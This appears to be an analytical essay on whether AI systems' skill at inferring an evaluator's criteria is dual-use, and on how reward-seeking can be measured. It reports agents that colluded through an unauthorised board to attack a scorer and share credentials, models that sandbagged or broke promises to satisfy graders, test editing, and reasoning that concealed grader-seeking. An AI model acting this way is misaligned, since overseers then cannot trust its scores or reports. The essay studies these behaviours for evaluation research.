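In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and wrote that they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. In its August account, OpenAI still named looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, but added the agents' beliefs about the grader. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face also replaced its wording about answer keys with a more cautious version on July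 30.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. It had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
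| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI model picked one primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The motives are hard to separate because a record of someone else's attempt might contain both a solution and clues about the scoring. But many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, which supports METR's reading. Both motives also depended on the same false belief, since an agent that trusted the flag it had derived would have needed neither a solution nor information about the scorer.

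The ranking of motives is one of the less certain findings because METR did not have time to check the labels carefully. The investigators had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR cannot rule out that it gave a misleading account. METR had no access for experiments to the other model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

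The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, these redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges making some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

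The evidence that the agents misjudged the scorer is much stronger. The agents repeatedly stated their mistaken belief in their messages, and OpenAI, which ran the grader, confirmed that the check was missing.

### What pooling did to the inference

The mistake spread through the message board. About ten hours in, the agent that had founded the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and told it that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL". The newcomer later coordinated hundreds of other agents. Their agreement added little evidence, because it all came from the same instructions and paper.

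The agents on the board were better at correcting beliefs they could test. Their sandboxes, the closed-off computers they worked on, sometimes restarted without warning. An early theory was that the sandboxes ran out of memory, but it lost support after agents reported restarts with plenty of memory free. When one agent predicted the time of the next wave of restarts, others quickly pointed out that the prediction was wrong. No agent posted a comparable report about the scorer, because an agent that submitted its answer was no longer there to describe the result.

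Even a few results could have corrected the belief. Suppose the group was 95% sure that the scorer checked how agents obtained their flags. Suppose also that such a check would catch a derived flag nine times out of ten. One pass with a derived flag would have lowered the group's confidence to 66%, and three independent passes would have lowered it to 2%.

Some agents tried to get such results by leaving programs running that would report to the board when the scorer started. METR saw them learn no more than the beginning of the command that launched the scorer, and could not determine how a later, more ambitious attempt ended. If the reports had included scores, 1,200 agents with one submission each would have shared a budget of up to 1,200 queries. Leaderboards have the same weakness when one entrant controls many accounts.

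Pooling also helps explain why information about the scorer became a popular goal. A way past the scorer would have helped nearly everyone on the board, while a solution helps only the agents that share a task. Many agents pursued this information without a clear idea of how the attack would provide it. METR describes a broad hope of finding something interesting to share. OpenAI quotes one agent's reasoning: "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

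A few agents gave up their own chances of passing to get information for the others. An agent can't use information that arrives after its run has ended, but the rest of the group can. If a discovery raised the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 agents, the group would gain three passes on average and lose at most one. An agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, then agreed after others urged it on, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

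OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication came from training agents to work together through an official tool, and the same training may have taught them to help one another. Their sacrifices are some evidence against the idea that each agent wanted only a high score for itself, though several of the volunteers thought they were poisoned and had little to lose. Other agents were more careful to protect their own chances. The agent that first proposed the reports on the scorer deleted its own reporting program minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

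## Is the capability dual-use? The argument premise by premise

A capability is dual-use if the same means serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The argument that criteria inference is dual-use runs as follows:

1. Serving an evaluator's purpose and gaming its score both need a model of what the evaluator rewards.
2. Whatever improves that model for one use improves it for the other.
3. Real scoring rules depart from the goals behind them.
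4. Training on scores favours whatever raises them.
5. Therefore, progress in learning people's preferences also raises the risk of gaming.

The conclusion survives, but in a weaker form than this.

### Gaming without a model of the grader

The main objection to the first premise comes from Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that learning from reward need not make a system want reward. Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends will probably go again. The enjoyment strengthens the thoughts that led there, which were about being hungry or the shop being nearby, not about the brain's reward system. Similarly, a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish away learns to put rubbish away. It may later discover what the button does, but its training has given it no reason to press the button.

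Training that selects for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward. Turner points out that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours approaching red objects as much as it favours seeking reward. Evolution likewise selected people for passing on their genes, but most people care more about other things.

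The same reasoning applies to gaming, and the tricks that Lyu and colleagues studied could have spread this way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* therefore distinguishes models that pursue selection itself from models with rote habits, such as hardcoding the answer to a faulty test. If "gaming" includes such habits, the first premise is false.

This premise is much more plausible for unfamiliar evaluators. A habit of padding fails with an evaluator that penalizes length, and a learner with a single attempt cannot find a new evaluator's weakness by trial and error, so it needs some idea of what the evaluator rewards. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris give a reason to expect training to encourage this kind of inference in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). Whenever a model has no ready habit for a training task but can work out what would score well, training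 strengthens that reasoning. But if developers used only a handful of scoring methods, a separate habit for each might be enough.

Turner also allowed that a broad mix of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, and had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model. That gap matters more now, because language models have already learned about graders when reinforcement learning begins, so the training has thoughts about reward to strengthen.

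### One error, two uses

A developer might hope to teach a model what people want without teaching it how a scorer errs, because a model can know one without the other. The agents in the ExploitGym incident, for example, knew the benchmark's goal but were wrong about its scoring rule.

But a learner often needs information about the error to find the goal. Suppose the support company's marker gives a long reply 8 out of 10 and a short one 6. A learner that doesn't correct the scores will infer that customers prefer the long reply. If it has learned that the marker adds 3 points for length, it can subtract them and get 5 for the long reply and 6 for the short one. It can then send the short reply. A learner that optimizes only for a high score can use the same information to pad its replies. The second premise therefore holds when evidence about people reaches the learner through a flawed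 scorer.

Other evidence doesn't come from the scorer. If the company calls customers a week later to ask whether the refund arrived, a model trained on their answers learns about the customers and nothing about the scorer. This helps less when the customer is also the evaluator, as when people rate a chatbot's answers, because knowing more about them could help a model either serve them or flatter them.

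*From Preference Data to Personalization* tested 14 models on messages that tempted them to agree with a claim they should have questioned or corrected. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to information about this user, not just to the presence of a profile. Because the users were synthetic and the messages were designed to elicit agreement, the figure does not estimate how often personalisation misleads real people.

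*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Two models wrote political explanations with and without a person's conversation history, and the person rated how closely each explanation reflected their views. The history raised these ratings only when the model had inferred the person's politics accurately. In those cases, ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale than when the model could not infer the person's views.

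This is the most direct support for the second premise, because the effect depended on the accuracy of the inference. But mirroring is not always gaming, since some readers may want an explanation in terms they already accept. The result also does not show that either model was trying to win approval.

Sycophancy can also increase without more information about the user. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic when given memories extracted from past chats than when given the chat history itself. The extracted memories cannot contain more information about the user than the chats they came from, so the increase must have another cause. Perhaps extraction makes the user's opinions more prominent or leaves out the context that qualified them.

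### Better evaluators

Reward models are built through preference learning, so progress in that field improves evaluators as well as the models they score. A more accurate evaluator has fewer errors to exploit, but the argument includes only the learner's gains from this progress.

Yet even a small omission can do harm if a learner optimises hard enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which value depends on several features, but a simplified measure, or proxy, includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. Maximising the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources used on those features could have raised the proxy instead.

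In Neth's example, the value of the world is happiness, x, plus beauty, y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best possible world has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. A proxy that counts only happiness leads to 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

| Starting point | Value at the start | Value after maximising happiness alone |
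|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 6 | 4.25 |
| 2 of each | 4 | 4.25 |

The same proxy makes the first world worse and the second slightly better. Neth concludes that maximising a proxy eventually does harm if the proxy omits a feature that the world already has some of, and if losing all of that feature would outweigh any gains elsewhere. Honesty could be such a feature for the support company. Customers may accept slightly less honesty in exchange for faster replies, but no increase in speed would make up for losing it entirely.

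Replacing the proxy as soon as it starts to fail would help. However, the version guaranteed to reach the best outcome requires measuring the features the proxy omits, and people use proxies because they cannot measure those features. Neth more modestly suggests stopping optimisation when things get worse, which requires only a sense of whether things are improving or worsening. A company might get that from complaints, unless the model has also learned to discourage them.

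These results concern the long run and do not show how much optimisation it takes before the harm begins, so an imperfect evaluator could remain useful throughout a developer's actual training. The third premise is still hard to deny. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, for example, a stronger judge made fewer marking errors but could not supply what the rubrics left out.

### What training on scores favours

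*From Preference Data to Personalization* also tested the fourth premise directly. The researchers asked Claude Opus to write marking rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they then trained copies of a small Llama model on an LLM judge's scores, using one rubric that emphasised the value and another that emphasised its opposite.

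For all 20 values, the copy trained to show the value ended up agreeing inappropriately more often than its counterpart. The average gap grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000. The researchers had picked these values as likely to have this effect. For 20 values picked at random, the gap was positive for some and negative for others, as one would expect if the model simply followed whatever each rubric rewarded.

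But a model that can find a flaw in its evaluator won't necessarily exploit it, and models differ greatly in how they use what they know about people. In the profile experiment, the increase in inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Jain and colleagues found that profiles drawn from users' conversations raised overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no significant change for GPT 5.1. The most capable models did not show the largest increases, which suggests that skill at inference alone does not determine how a model behaves.

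Developers can influence this disposition. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many models probably finish training without adopting hacks that would have scored well, because they never tried them. What a model learned before reinforcement learning also still shapes its behaviour. One technique, inoculation prompting, changes the training instructions to match what the scorer rewards. A model that exploits a flaw in the scoring is then still following instructions, so training does less to teach it to ignore them.

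The best reply is that developers usually also use scores to train dispositions, so a model may learn only which situations reward honesty, as o3 may have done in its safety training. OpenAI warns that training a model directly against reasoning about graders may teach it to avoid detection.

Capability training can also shift a model's disposition toward reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave copies of OpenAI's o3 opposite beliefs about its grader. A copy from late in capability training broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. Neither copy had received safety training, so the result indicates what developers have to counteract rather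 than how the released model behaves.

The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that progress in preference learning makes models more able to game flawed evaluators. Whether they do so more often depends on how quickly evaluators improve and how well developers train models not to game them, and the answer could differ between companies.

### Whether this is just general intelligence

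A sceptic could accept that conclusion and still object that calling criteria inference dual-use adds nothing to the observation that intelligence is dual-use. Inferring what an evaluator wants takes language, memory and reasoning, all of which can serve good or bad ends.

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, discusses theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe and intend, and notes that it may help AI systems cooperate with people but also deceive and manipulate them. Ward also draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that communication depends on this ability because a speaker who means something by a remark must intend the listener to recognise that the speaker wants a response. A customer support model without this ability could not take "I'm still waiting for my refund" as a request, so developers cannot remove the skill and keep a useful assistant.

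The dual-use label is useful when something narrower than general intelligence changes the skill or its use. After specialised training, Qiu and colleagues' small models predicted travellers' choices better than a much larger model without that training. In the personalisation experiment, one paragraph about the user changed models' behaviour but not their general ability. A company deciding whether to store such profiles needs to know how they affect service and flattery, and the general point that intelligence can be used well or badly is little help with that. For the most capable models, though, much of the skill probably comes with general ability, so the sceptic is largely right about them.

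### Pathogens, hacking tools and marking schemes

In biology, "dual-use" often describes knowledge that is dangerous only when combined with materials. An experiment that makes a virus spread more easily could help scientists prepare for a pandemic or help someone start one, but both uses require samples, equipment and a laboratory. Governments can license the laboratories, and companies that make DNA can screen their orders.

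Access is harder to restrict in cybersecurity, because software is easy to copy. A program that breaks into computers can help a company test its defences or a criminal get past them. Since 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about 40 countries, has covered some of these tools. Defenders also rely on fixing flaws in software. A researcher who finds one can report it privately and give the software's maker time to fix it before anyone publishes the details.

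Criteria inference requires no rare materials, and ordinary assistants can already do it. The closest equivalent to a controlled material is information about a particular evaluator, such as its rubric, code, past verdicts and responses to queries, all of which the evaluator's owner can restrict. An owner who finds a flaw, such as a grader overrating length, can also fix it before using the grader in training.

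Secrecy does more harm here, however, because every honest learner can use the marking scheme, whereas few people have an honest use for a dangerous virus. Withholding information also doesn't guarantee caution. The ExploitGym agents attacked another company partly to find out how their scorer worked.

Another difference is who does the harm. Licences and export controls are meant to keep dangerous things away from people who would misuse them. But a model may game its evaluator because training has given it a disposition to seek high scores, even if the company and its customers all want honest service. Vetting customers would not help with that, so the model's disposition matters here, whereas a virus sample has no disposition to consider.

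### Two models with equal skill

The support company could have two models that are equally good at criteria inference. Both infer that customers want their problems solved and that the marker adds points for length, but one follows the company's goal and the other follows the scoring rule. The company would want to know which model follows its goal.

The company will learn little from ordinary conversations, because the goal and the scoring rule usually agree. If they conflict in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing no conflict. The company would learn more by creating situations in which the two models should behave differently.

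| Situation | Model that follows the goal | Model that follows the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| One line would solve the problem | Writes one line | Pads the reply |
| The marker starts to prefer short replies | Still explains where customers need it | Shortens everything |
| Customers start to prefer phone calls, but the marker does not change | Offers to call | Keeps writing long replies |
| The company switches the marker off | Carries on as before | Hard to predict, and may carry on out of habit |

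The second test can mislead, because a model that follows the goal might take the marker's new preference as a sign of what customers want. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem and call it belief transfer. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law favoured a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. They solved the problem by changing both beliefs at once, in opposite directions. In the support example, the company would teach one copy of each model that the marker prefers short replies and customers prefer long ones, and teach another copy the reverse. If both copies follow the preference of the same party, whether the marker or the customers, that party's preference is the one that guides the model.

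Finding a representation of the marker's bias or the customers' wishes inside a model would not identify which model it is, because the two models are equally skilled and each represents both. Researchers would have to alter one of the representations and see whether the model's choices changed.

In two cases, no observation of behaviour can tell the models apart. In the first, the goal and the scoring rule agree in every situation that will ever arise. The models will then always act alike, so not knowing which one it has does the company no harm.

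In the second case, the model that follows the scoring rule suspects that every conflict is a test and that a hidden scorer rewards loyalty to the goal, so it sends the same one-line reply as the other model each time. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of reasoning when they stated a grader's preference in the prompt. One model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. Changing a model's beliefs through training avoids the problem only while the model fails to notice the change, and Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether more capable models will also fail to notice. If they do notice, the two models would differ only in conversations that the model following the scoring rule believed nobody was scoring, and the company could not create such a conversation on purpose.

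## Measuring the skill and the disposition to exploit it

The support company's two models infer criteria equally well and differ only in what they do with the result. A single test score cannot show this, because a model may score well by working out the criteria, by exploiting them, or both. Keeping these apart takes at least five measurements:

- Discovery: does the model find the right criterion?
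- Efficiency: how many queries does it use compared with an ideal learner?
- Transfer: does the skill carry over to new tasks?
- Divergence: once the model has found the criterion, how far do its score and the real quality of its work move apart?
- Loyalty: when the grader and the user want different things, which of them does the model follow?

### One model, five results

Suppose a model plays the toy game 100 times. Each game uses a criterion drawn at random from the list of 16, the replies are reliable, and the model names the criterion at the end of each game.

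| Measurement | Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Name the criterion | Right in 80 games | About 6 by guessing |
| Efficiency | Count the rewrites in the games it got right | 6 on average | 4 for an ideal learner |
| Transfer | Find a hidden rule for dinner menus, again one of 16 | Right in 50 games out of 100 | 80 with paragraphs |
| Divergence | Compare its paragraphs before and after it finds the criterion | The script passes 95%, up from 40%; readers like 50%, down from 60% | Both would rise if the criterion served readers |
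| Loyalty | Teach one copy that the script rewards metaphors and readers dislike them, and another copy the reverse | Metaphors in 70% of the first copy's paragraphs and 20% of the second's | The second copy would use more if the model followed readers |

This model learns fairly well, though its skill is partly specific to paragraphs. After it finds the criterion, its score rises by 55 points and readers' approval falls by 10, so the two diverge by 65 points. It also follows the script over the readers by 50 points.

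High divergence does not prove disloyalty, since the model may wrongly believe that readers love metaphors.

### Finding a hidden rule

Games with hidden rules are the closest existing tests of discovery. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tested 12 language models on one. The player sees three items, such as a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, and has to find the category an examiner has in mind. It can propose three new items at a time and learn whether they fit.

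In this example the category is animals, but the first three items are vertebrates. A model that guesses "vertebrates" and proposes three more of them will get a yes every time. Only a test that should get a no if the guess is right, such as three insects, can show that the guess is too narrow. A learner in the toy game would make the same mistake if it put a metaphor about the sea in every paragraph and concluded that the script rewards sea imagery.

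The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the category in 75% of 100 games. Models tended to do worse the more often they proposed items they expected to fit (correlation −0.78). Such proposals made up about 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for models without extended reasoning.

A model can also fail because it cannot act on a rule it knows. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) checked for this with 70 text games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games, but won 69 when the researchers told it the rules, so discovery was its main difficulty.

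*Witness* (2026) reports a similar check on eight puzzle games, comparing a prompt that gave the rules with a control prompt of equal length that gave only general advice. The rules raised Claude Opus 5's score by 34.1 points to 97.8, close to the maximum, but raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, by only 1.0 point to 10.1. Qwen could hardly play the games even when given the rules. Without the check, an examiner might have attributed its low score to a failure to discover them.

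### Counting queries against an ideal learner

The ideal learner in the toy game needs four rewrites. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) gives a more general limit for hidden rules. Let p be the learner's belief in the true rule before the first query, which must be at most one half, and let γ be the least information, in bits, that any answer is guaranteed to carry. The number of queries is then at most

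(1/γ) × log₂(1 / 2p) + 1,

with the first term rounded to a whole number. In the toy game p is 1/16, and halving the candidates guarantees 1 bit per reply, so the limit is 3 + 1 = 4. If the learner chooses less well, so that the likelier reply sometimes has a 75% chance, the guarantee falls to about 0.42 bits and the limit rises to about eight. The invented model's average of six could come from uneven splits like this, or from good questions whose answers it did not fully use.

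An experimenter can separate these two weaknesses by having a program take over one part of the task. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), GPT-4o played *Guess Who?*, a game in which players identify a hidden character by asking yes-or-no questions. It won 62% of its games unaided and 90% when Bayesian methods helped with both the questions and the guesses. Help with either one alone also raised its success rate, so GPT-4o was weak at both. GPT-4o is an old model, but the same comparison would work with a new one.

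Query counts alone can mislead. In Battleday and colleagues' games, people averaged 49 steps and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46 on the levels that both completed. Gemini appears as efficient as people only because this comparison excludes the levels it failed. The benchmark does not score efficiency, since a penalty for extra steps would discourage experiments that lead to discoveries.

An ideal learner can also show how sure a model should be. In the flight task, Tsvilodub and colleagues compared each model's uncertainty about which flight to recommend with the Bayesian Assistant's. The correlation was 0.61 for the copy trained on Bayesian guesses and 0.30 for the copy trained on perfect answers. A model that commits too early may do well on easy travellers but fail on unusual ones, and average accuracy can hide those failures.

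Testing transfer requires tasks that differ from the ones a model has practised. *Witness* includes a test in which models practise on games with hidden rules, then face unseen rules and tasks from outside the set. Qiu and colleagues ran a more practical version, moving models from flights to a simulated shop. New rules in a familiar game are an easier test than new tasks, because the model has already learned how to ask questions and interpret the replies.

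### A signal of discovery inside a model

Jiang and colleagues used their 50-criterion game to study whether a model has an internal signal for being on the right track. They built that signal from synthetic conversations. The game also looks well suited to testing discovery, though they did not use it for that.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these conversations, playing the part of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. In each, the player rewrites between three and eight Wikipedia paragraphs, with up to five attempts at each. The researchers chose in advance when the player would discover the right criterion, picking a point at random between the second and sixth paragraphs. The player tries plausible but wrong criteria until then, and from then on it states the right one and meets it on the first attempt. A program checked whether the rewrites met simple criteria, such as including a dash, and Opus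 checked the others, such as naming a musical instrument.

The researchers then ran the conversations through Qwen3-8B and recorded its internal activity. In one example, the player has discovered that the criterion is a dash and writes, "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The researchers took the average activity on the words after the dash and subtracted the average on the words before it. They averaged these differences over all the conversations to get a direction in the model's activity, which they call the value axis.

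On 25 criteria that were not used to build it, the axis scored a word from after the point where a paragraph met its criterion higher than a word from before that point more than 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Position may explain part of this result, because the later word also comes further into the paragraph. Position is unlikely to explain all of it, because the score also dropped just before Qwen3-8B changed course on a mathematics problem and was usually higher for correct code than for code with errors.

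The 95% figure measures how well the signal separates words in scripted conversations, not how often Qwen3-8B can find a criterion. Jiang and colleagues avoided real play because it "produces noisy and uncontrolled trajectories". That is a good reason to build the signal from scripted conversations, but it means the study did not measure models' skill or rank them by it.

The signal also seems to track confidence rather than truth. The researchers trained models to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "keyboard", and then told them to use it when naming variables in code. The models wrote fewer comments, as Qwen3-8B did when the researchers strengthened the signal directly. A player that was sure of the wrong criterion might therefore show the same signal as a player that had found the right one.

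### How a skill test can go wrong

A model can pass a discovery test from memory. Bertolazzi and colleagues based their game on a 1960 puzzle in which people see the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and have to find the rule behind them, which is any increasing sequence. They replaced the numbers with categories of things because the original puzzle is very likely in language models' training data. Jiang and colleagues' list of 50 criteria is now public too, so it may end up in future models' training data. Battleday and colleagues keep 49 of their 70 games private for this reason.

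A model can also seem to infer preferences when it has only made a lucky assumption. If 60% of the travellers in a test want the cheapest flight, a model that assumes everyone does, a habit van Steenkiste and Linzen describe, will be right about 60% of them without learning anything from their feedback. A useful control is to repeat the test with random feedback. Any remaining accuracy above chance must come from something other than the feedback. In the toy game, the model's accuracy should fall to about 6%.

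The opposite problem is a model that hides what it can do. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The released o3 also sometimes underperformed when a high score would have blocked its deployment.

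A model that hides its skill by never naming the right criterion is easy to catch. Random guessing in 100 toy games would have only about a 0.2% chance of never being right, so a score of zero would suggest that the model knew the answers and avoided them. A model could instead hide its skill by guessing at random. An examiner could then check whether its paragraphs pass more often than expected from its stated guesses, or whether a signal like the value axis rises when the evidence is first enough to identify the criterion. The second check is speculative, since nobody has shown that the signal survives an attempt to hide it.

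### When the score and the work move apart

Software benchmarks come closest to measuring divergence. A coding agent sees some tests but not others, and its scores on the two sets are compared. In *SpecBench* (2026), strong and weak models all scored close to the maximum on the visible tests. The weaker models scored much lower on the hidden tests, and even the strongest had some gap between the two scores.

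This is evidence that skill can reduce gaming. The paper attributes the result to stronger models being better at inferring what the visible tests are for, so they build software that also passes the hidden ones. But it measured strength with a general knowledge exam, which is a crude stand-in for criteria inference, and stronger models differ from weaker ones in many other ways.

Gaps between visible and hidden scores have several causes. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which covers machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts, most runs did at least slightly worse on hidden data. The gap was larger in runs that an AI judge had labelled as reward hacking. However, the judge had seen the hidden scores when it chose the labels, so the larger gap mainly confirms that the labels are consistent.

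Visible scores can also be a good guide. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, ranking 14 models by visible score gave almost the same order as ranking them by hidden score, with a correlation of 0.96. Picking the attempt with the highest visible score out of a model's eight raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain from picking the attempt with the highest hidden score. But a ranking doesn't show whether visible scores are inflated, because adding 20 points to every model's visible score would leave the order unchanged.

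*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) has a more direct measure, called the Mislead gap:

gap = score through the shortcut − score on the same task without it.

An agent that scores 90 when it can read the answer file and 60 when it cannot has a gap of 30 points.

None of these comparisons separates a model that has inferred the grader's criterion from one that has stumbled on something that scores well, so divergence after inference appears to be the only one of the five measurements without an established benchmark. To build one, an examiner could first ask the model to predict the grader's verdicts on new pairs of answers, which would show whether it had found the criterion. People who did not know the criterion would then rate the work the model produced before and after finding it. These ratings would be the expensive part, but they are needed to distinguish real quality from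 another score.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Loyalty is easier to define when the grader's preference is known to conflict with the user's. Højmark and colleagues measure it through reward-seeking, the extent to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor in ordinary use.

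A model can score highly without being a reward-seeker. The boat that circled for power-ups doesn't count as one because it had no concept of a grader. A model that metagames isn't necessarily a reward-seeker either, because it can reason about its grader and then ignore it. The definition does include a model that pleases its grader only to protect a later plan, so it doesn't distinguish scheming from simply wanting reward.

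Their method, contrastive belief updates, works as follows:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and another party, such as users, prefers the alternative. They then describe a second world with the preferences swapped.
2. A language model expands the descriptions into memos, news articles, manuals and other documents. These cover what each party rewards but never how an AI behaves, so that a model cannot simply copy an example.
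3. The researchers train one copy of the model on about 9,200 documents from the first world, and another copy on the same number from the second.
4. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the prompts do not mention either preference.
5. The researchers count how often each copy writes code in a given style and subtract one rate from the other.

If f is the style and R is the share of answers that use it, the result is

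gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f).

A positive gap means the model tends to favor the grader. The invented model's gap was 70 − 20 = 50 points. Swapping both preferences at once guards against belief transfer.

The styles are matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so the model has little reason of its own to prefer either. The rate of a style that is already very common or very rare has little room to change, so Højmark and colleagues also report the gap in log-odds, a scale on which a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as one from 95% to 98%.

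They applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 taken during its capability training, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. Gaps between the other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law) changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to whatever it read. The growth was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. All the results come from a single training run.

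The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model can finish its task only with a restricted tool, and it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task, not honesty, raised the rate of broken promises from 24% to 40% at the early checkpoint and from 9% to 87% at the late one.

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on whether it thought the grader wanted honesty. A second test, in which the model was pressured to falsify a safety log, showed the same pattern.

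The gaps are more informative than the separate rates. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

### Testing the method on known loyalties

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose loyalties they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, each to please a different party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. In one comparison, the version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points.

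The results for the version trained to please users were less clear. On the other three tests, it leaned slightly towards the grader when the grader and users conflicted. The researchers attribute this to the model, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users had worked least well. The training had still moved the model towards users. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but an auditor testing an unfamiliar model could not rely on it and might report the wrong loyalty.

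Redwood Research supplied two further models, which it had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalised the cheating more. The documents did not mention editing tests, so the training seems to have taught a broader habit of pleasing the grader as well as the specific method of editing tests.

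These results support using the method to compare versions of one model, such as checkpoints from a training run. It is less suited to ranking different models publicly, because each result requires fine-tuning the model, which outsiders often cannot do, and because what OpenAI's leadership wants is less relevant to Kimi K2.5 than to an OpenAI model.

### Why a prompt or a chain of thought is not enough

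Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the grader's preference in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources than training on thousands of documents. Both the early and late o3 checkpoints leaned towards the grader's preference, but the gaps did not consistently grow with training. In some versions of the prompt, the early checkpoint even looked more reward-seeking than the late one.

This is probably because a prompt with two conflicting preferences looks like a test, so a strong reward-seeker may side with users and look loyal. Small changes can reverse the result. GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons, but the gaps became −9 and −5 after the researchers added a line hinting at a subtle bug. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps regardless of which side it favoured.

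A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it is trying to satisfy a grader. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two checkpoints wrote about satisfying a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted as if to satisfy one in 39% to 42%. They therefore sometimes acted this way without writing about it, as Anthropic's readings of internal activity would also suggest. In other transcripts, the model discussed the grader at length, but its final choice had no clear connection to the discussion. An AI model labeled the transcripts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

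One weakness of training on documents is that a model may learn a preference but fail to recall it during a task. A gap of zero could therefore mean either that the model ignores its grader or that it did not recall the preference. In their reasoning, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's, so part of the gap could reflect which preference the model remembered rather than which one it chose to follow. Failed recall cannot explain every case, though. In one transcript from the promise test, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, reasoned that the grader would want the tests to pass, and broke its promise.

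Højmark and colleagues also searched about 80,000 samples for signs that a model suspected someone had planted the belief. They found one, in which a model wondered whether the information about grading was a red herring. But the search could find only suspicions that a model had written down.

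## Governing what evaluators reveal and how models use it

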